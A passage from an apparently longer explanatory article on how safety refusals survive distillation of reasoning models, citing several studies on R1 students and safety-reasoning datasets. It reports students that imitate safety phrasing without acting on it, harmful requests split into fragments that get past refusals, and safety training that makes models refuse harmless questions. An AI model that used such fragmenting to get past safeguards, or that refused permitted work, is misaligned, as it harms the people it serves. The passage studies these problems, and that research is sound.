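After training, the model overrode its own doubts almost ten times less often on unanswerable questions, and its reasoning about them was half as long. Its internal ability to detect a faulty premise had not changed, but it had learned to act on its doubts. It also still refused dangerous requests. Training on probabilities worked here, but the teacher and student were the same model, so the result doesn't show that R1's logits would have protected its students in the same way.

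### What the reasoning adds to the answer

A teacher's written reasoning can show which detail of a request led it to refuse, as in the earlier example of household chemicals. A student benefits only if it learns to reason as the teacher does and its answers depend on that reasoning.

Kini and colleagues use the chain rule for KL divergence to separate a model's reasoning from its answer. Applied to a student and its teacher, with $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer, it gives

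$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(z,y \mid x) \,\|\, p_T(z,y \mid x)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(z \mid x) \,\|\, p_T(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_S}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(y \mid x,z) \,\|\, p_T(y \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term on the right measures how differently the two models reason, and the second measures how differently they answer after the same reasoning. If a student copied the step from reasoning to answer perfectly, the second term would be zero, but the student could still refuse the wrong requests because it reasoned differently from the teacher.

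This is plausible because a model's reasoning affects what it does. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) fixed a particular piece of reasoning and sampled the rest of the reply repeatedly. The model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less than when it wrote new reasoning each time.

The same study found that the 8-billion-parameter R1 student's decision depended mostly on the first sentence of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B's decision developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that distillation may be one cause, since the student learned to imitate reasoning without having to discover through trial and reward which reasoning works. Its text would then look like deliberation but only partly function as it. They did not test this explanation against a student trained in another way, and the two models differ in many other respects.

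The training loss makes such imitation likely because it counts every token equally, and DeepSeek's samples averaged more than 5,000 tokens. A student can lower its loss a good deal by learning phrases such as "I should consider who could be hurt", whether or not its answer depends on that consideration.

### Safety reasoning as training data

Several groups have tried to repair the safety of reasoning models by training them on written reasoning about dangerous requests. *Safety for Whom?* describes the main variants. SafeChain uses long reasoning from a stronger model, SafePath trains the model only to begin with a short passage about safety, and UnsafeChain supplies corrected answers to prompts that had led to unsafe answers.

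The teacher's ordinary reasoning is not always good training data. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used R1 as the teacher and found that the data showed overthinking, inconsistency and too little awareness of safety. The researchers rewrote their instructions to R1 to counter all three faults. The student's examples therefore reflected the developer's instructions as well as the teacher's disposition, as with the "censorship-safe" text that DeepSeek requested from Claude.

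Safety reasoning from a different model family can also damage the student's abilities. When Lee and colleagues trained students on text from each other's family, reasoning performance fell noticeably in every case, although an R1 student trained on text from Qwen3-8B became 25.3 percent safer. Zhang and colleagues' students also lost mathematical accuracy after training on o1-mini's answers. Lee and colleagues' models kept their abilities when they learned from their own safe reasoning. Instructions that asked for extra steps of thought, instead of simply telling the model to refuse, seemed to make the resulting text less safe.

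*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) measured how much safety the R1 students had lost relative to their undistilled counterparts, then gave the whole series further safety training. The retrained students were safer even than the counterparts that had previously been safer than them, with no notable loss of reasoning. The safety loss was therefore reversible in that test, but through separate safety training rather than anything in R1's original samples.

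A model that scores well after such training may have learned only a shallow rule. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested versions of the 7-billion-parameter R1 student trained with SafePath and with STAR-1, a small filtered set of safety reasoning. Both refused every harmful request that appeared openly in a long text. They refused less reliably when the researchers split the request into fragments that the model had to combine to recognize the harm. Such safety training could also make the model less willing to answer harmless questions.
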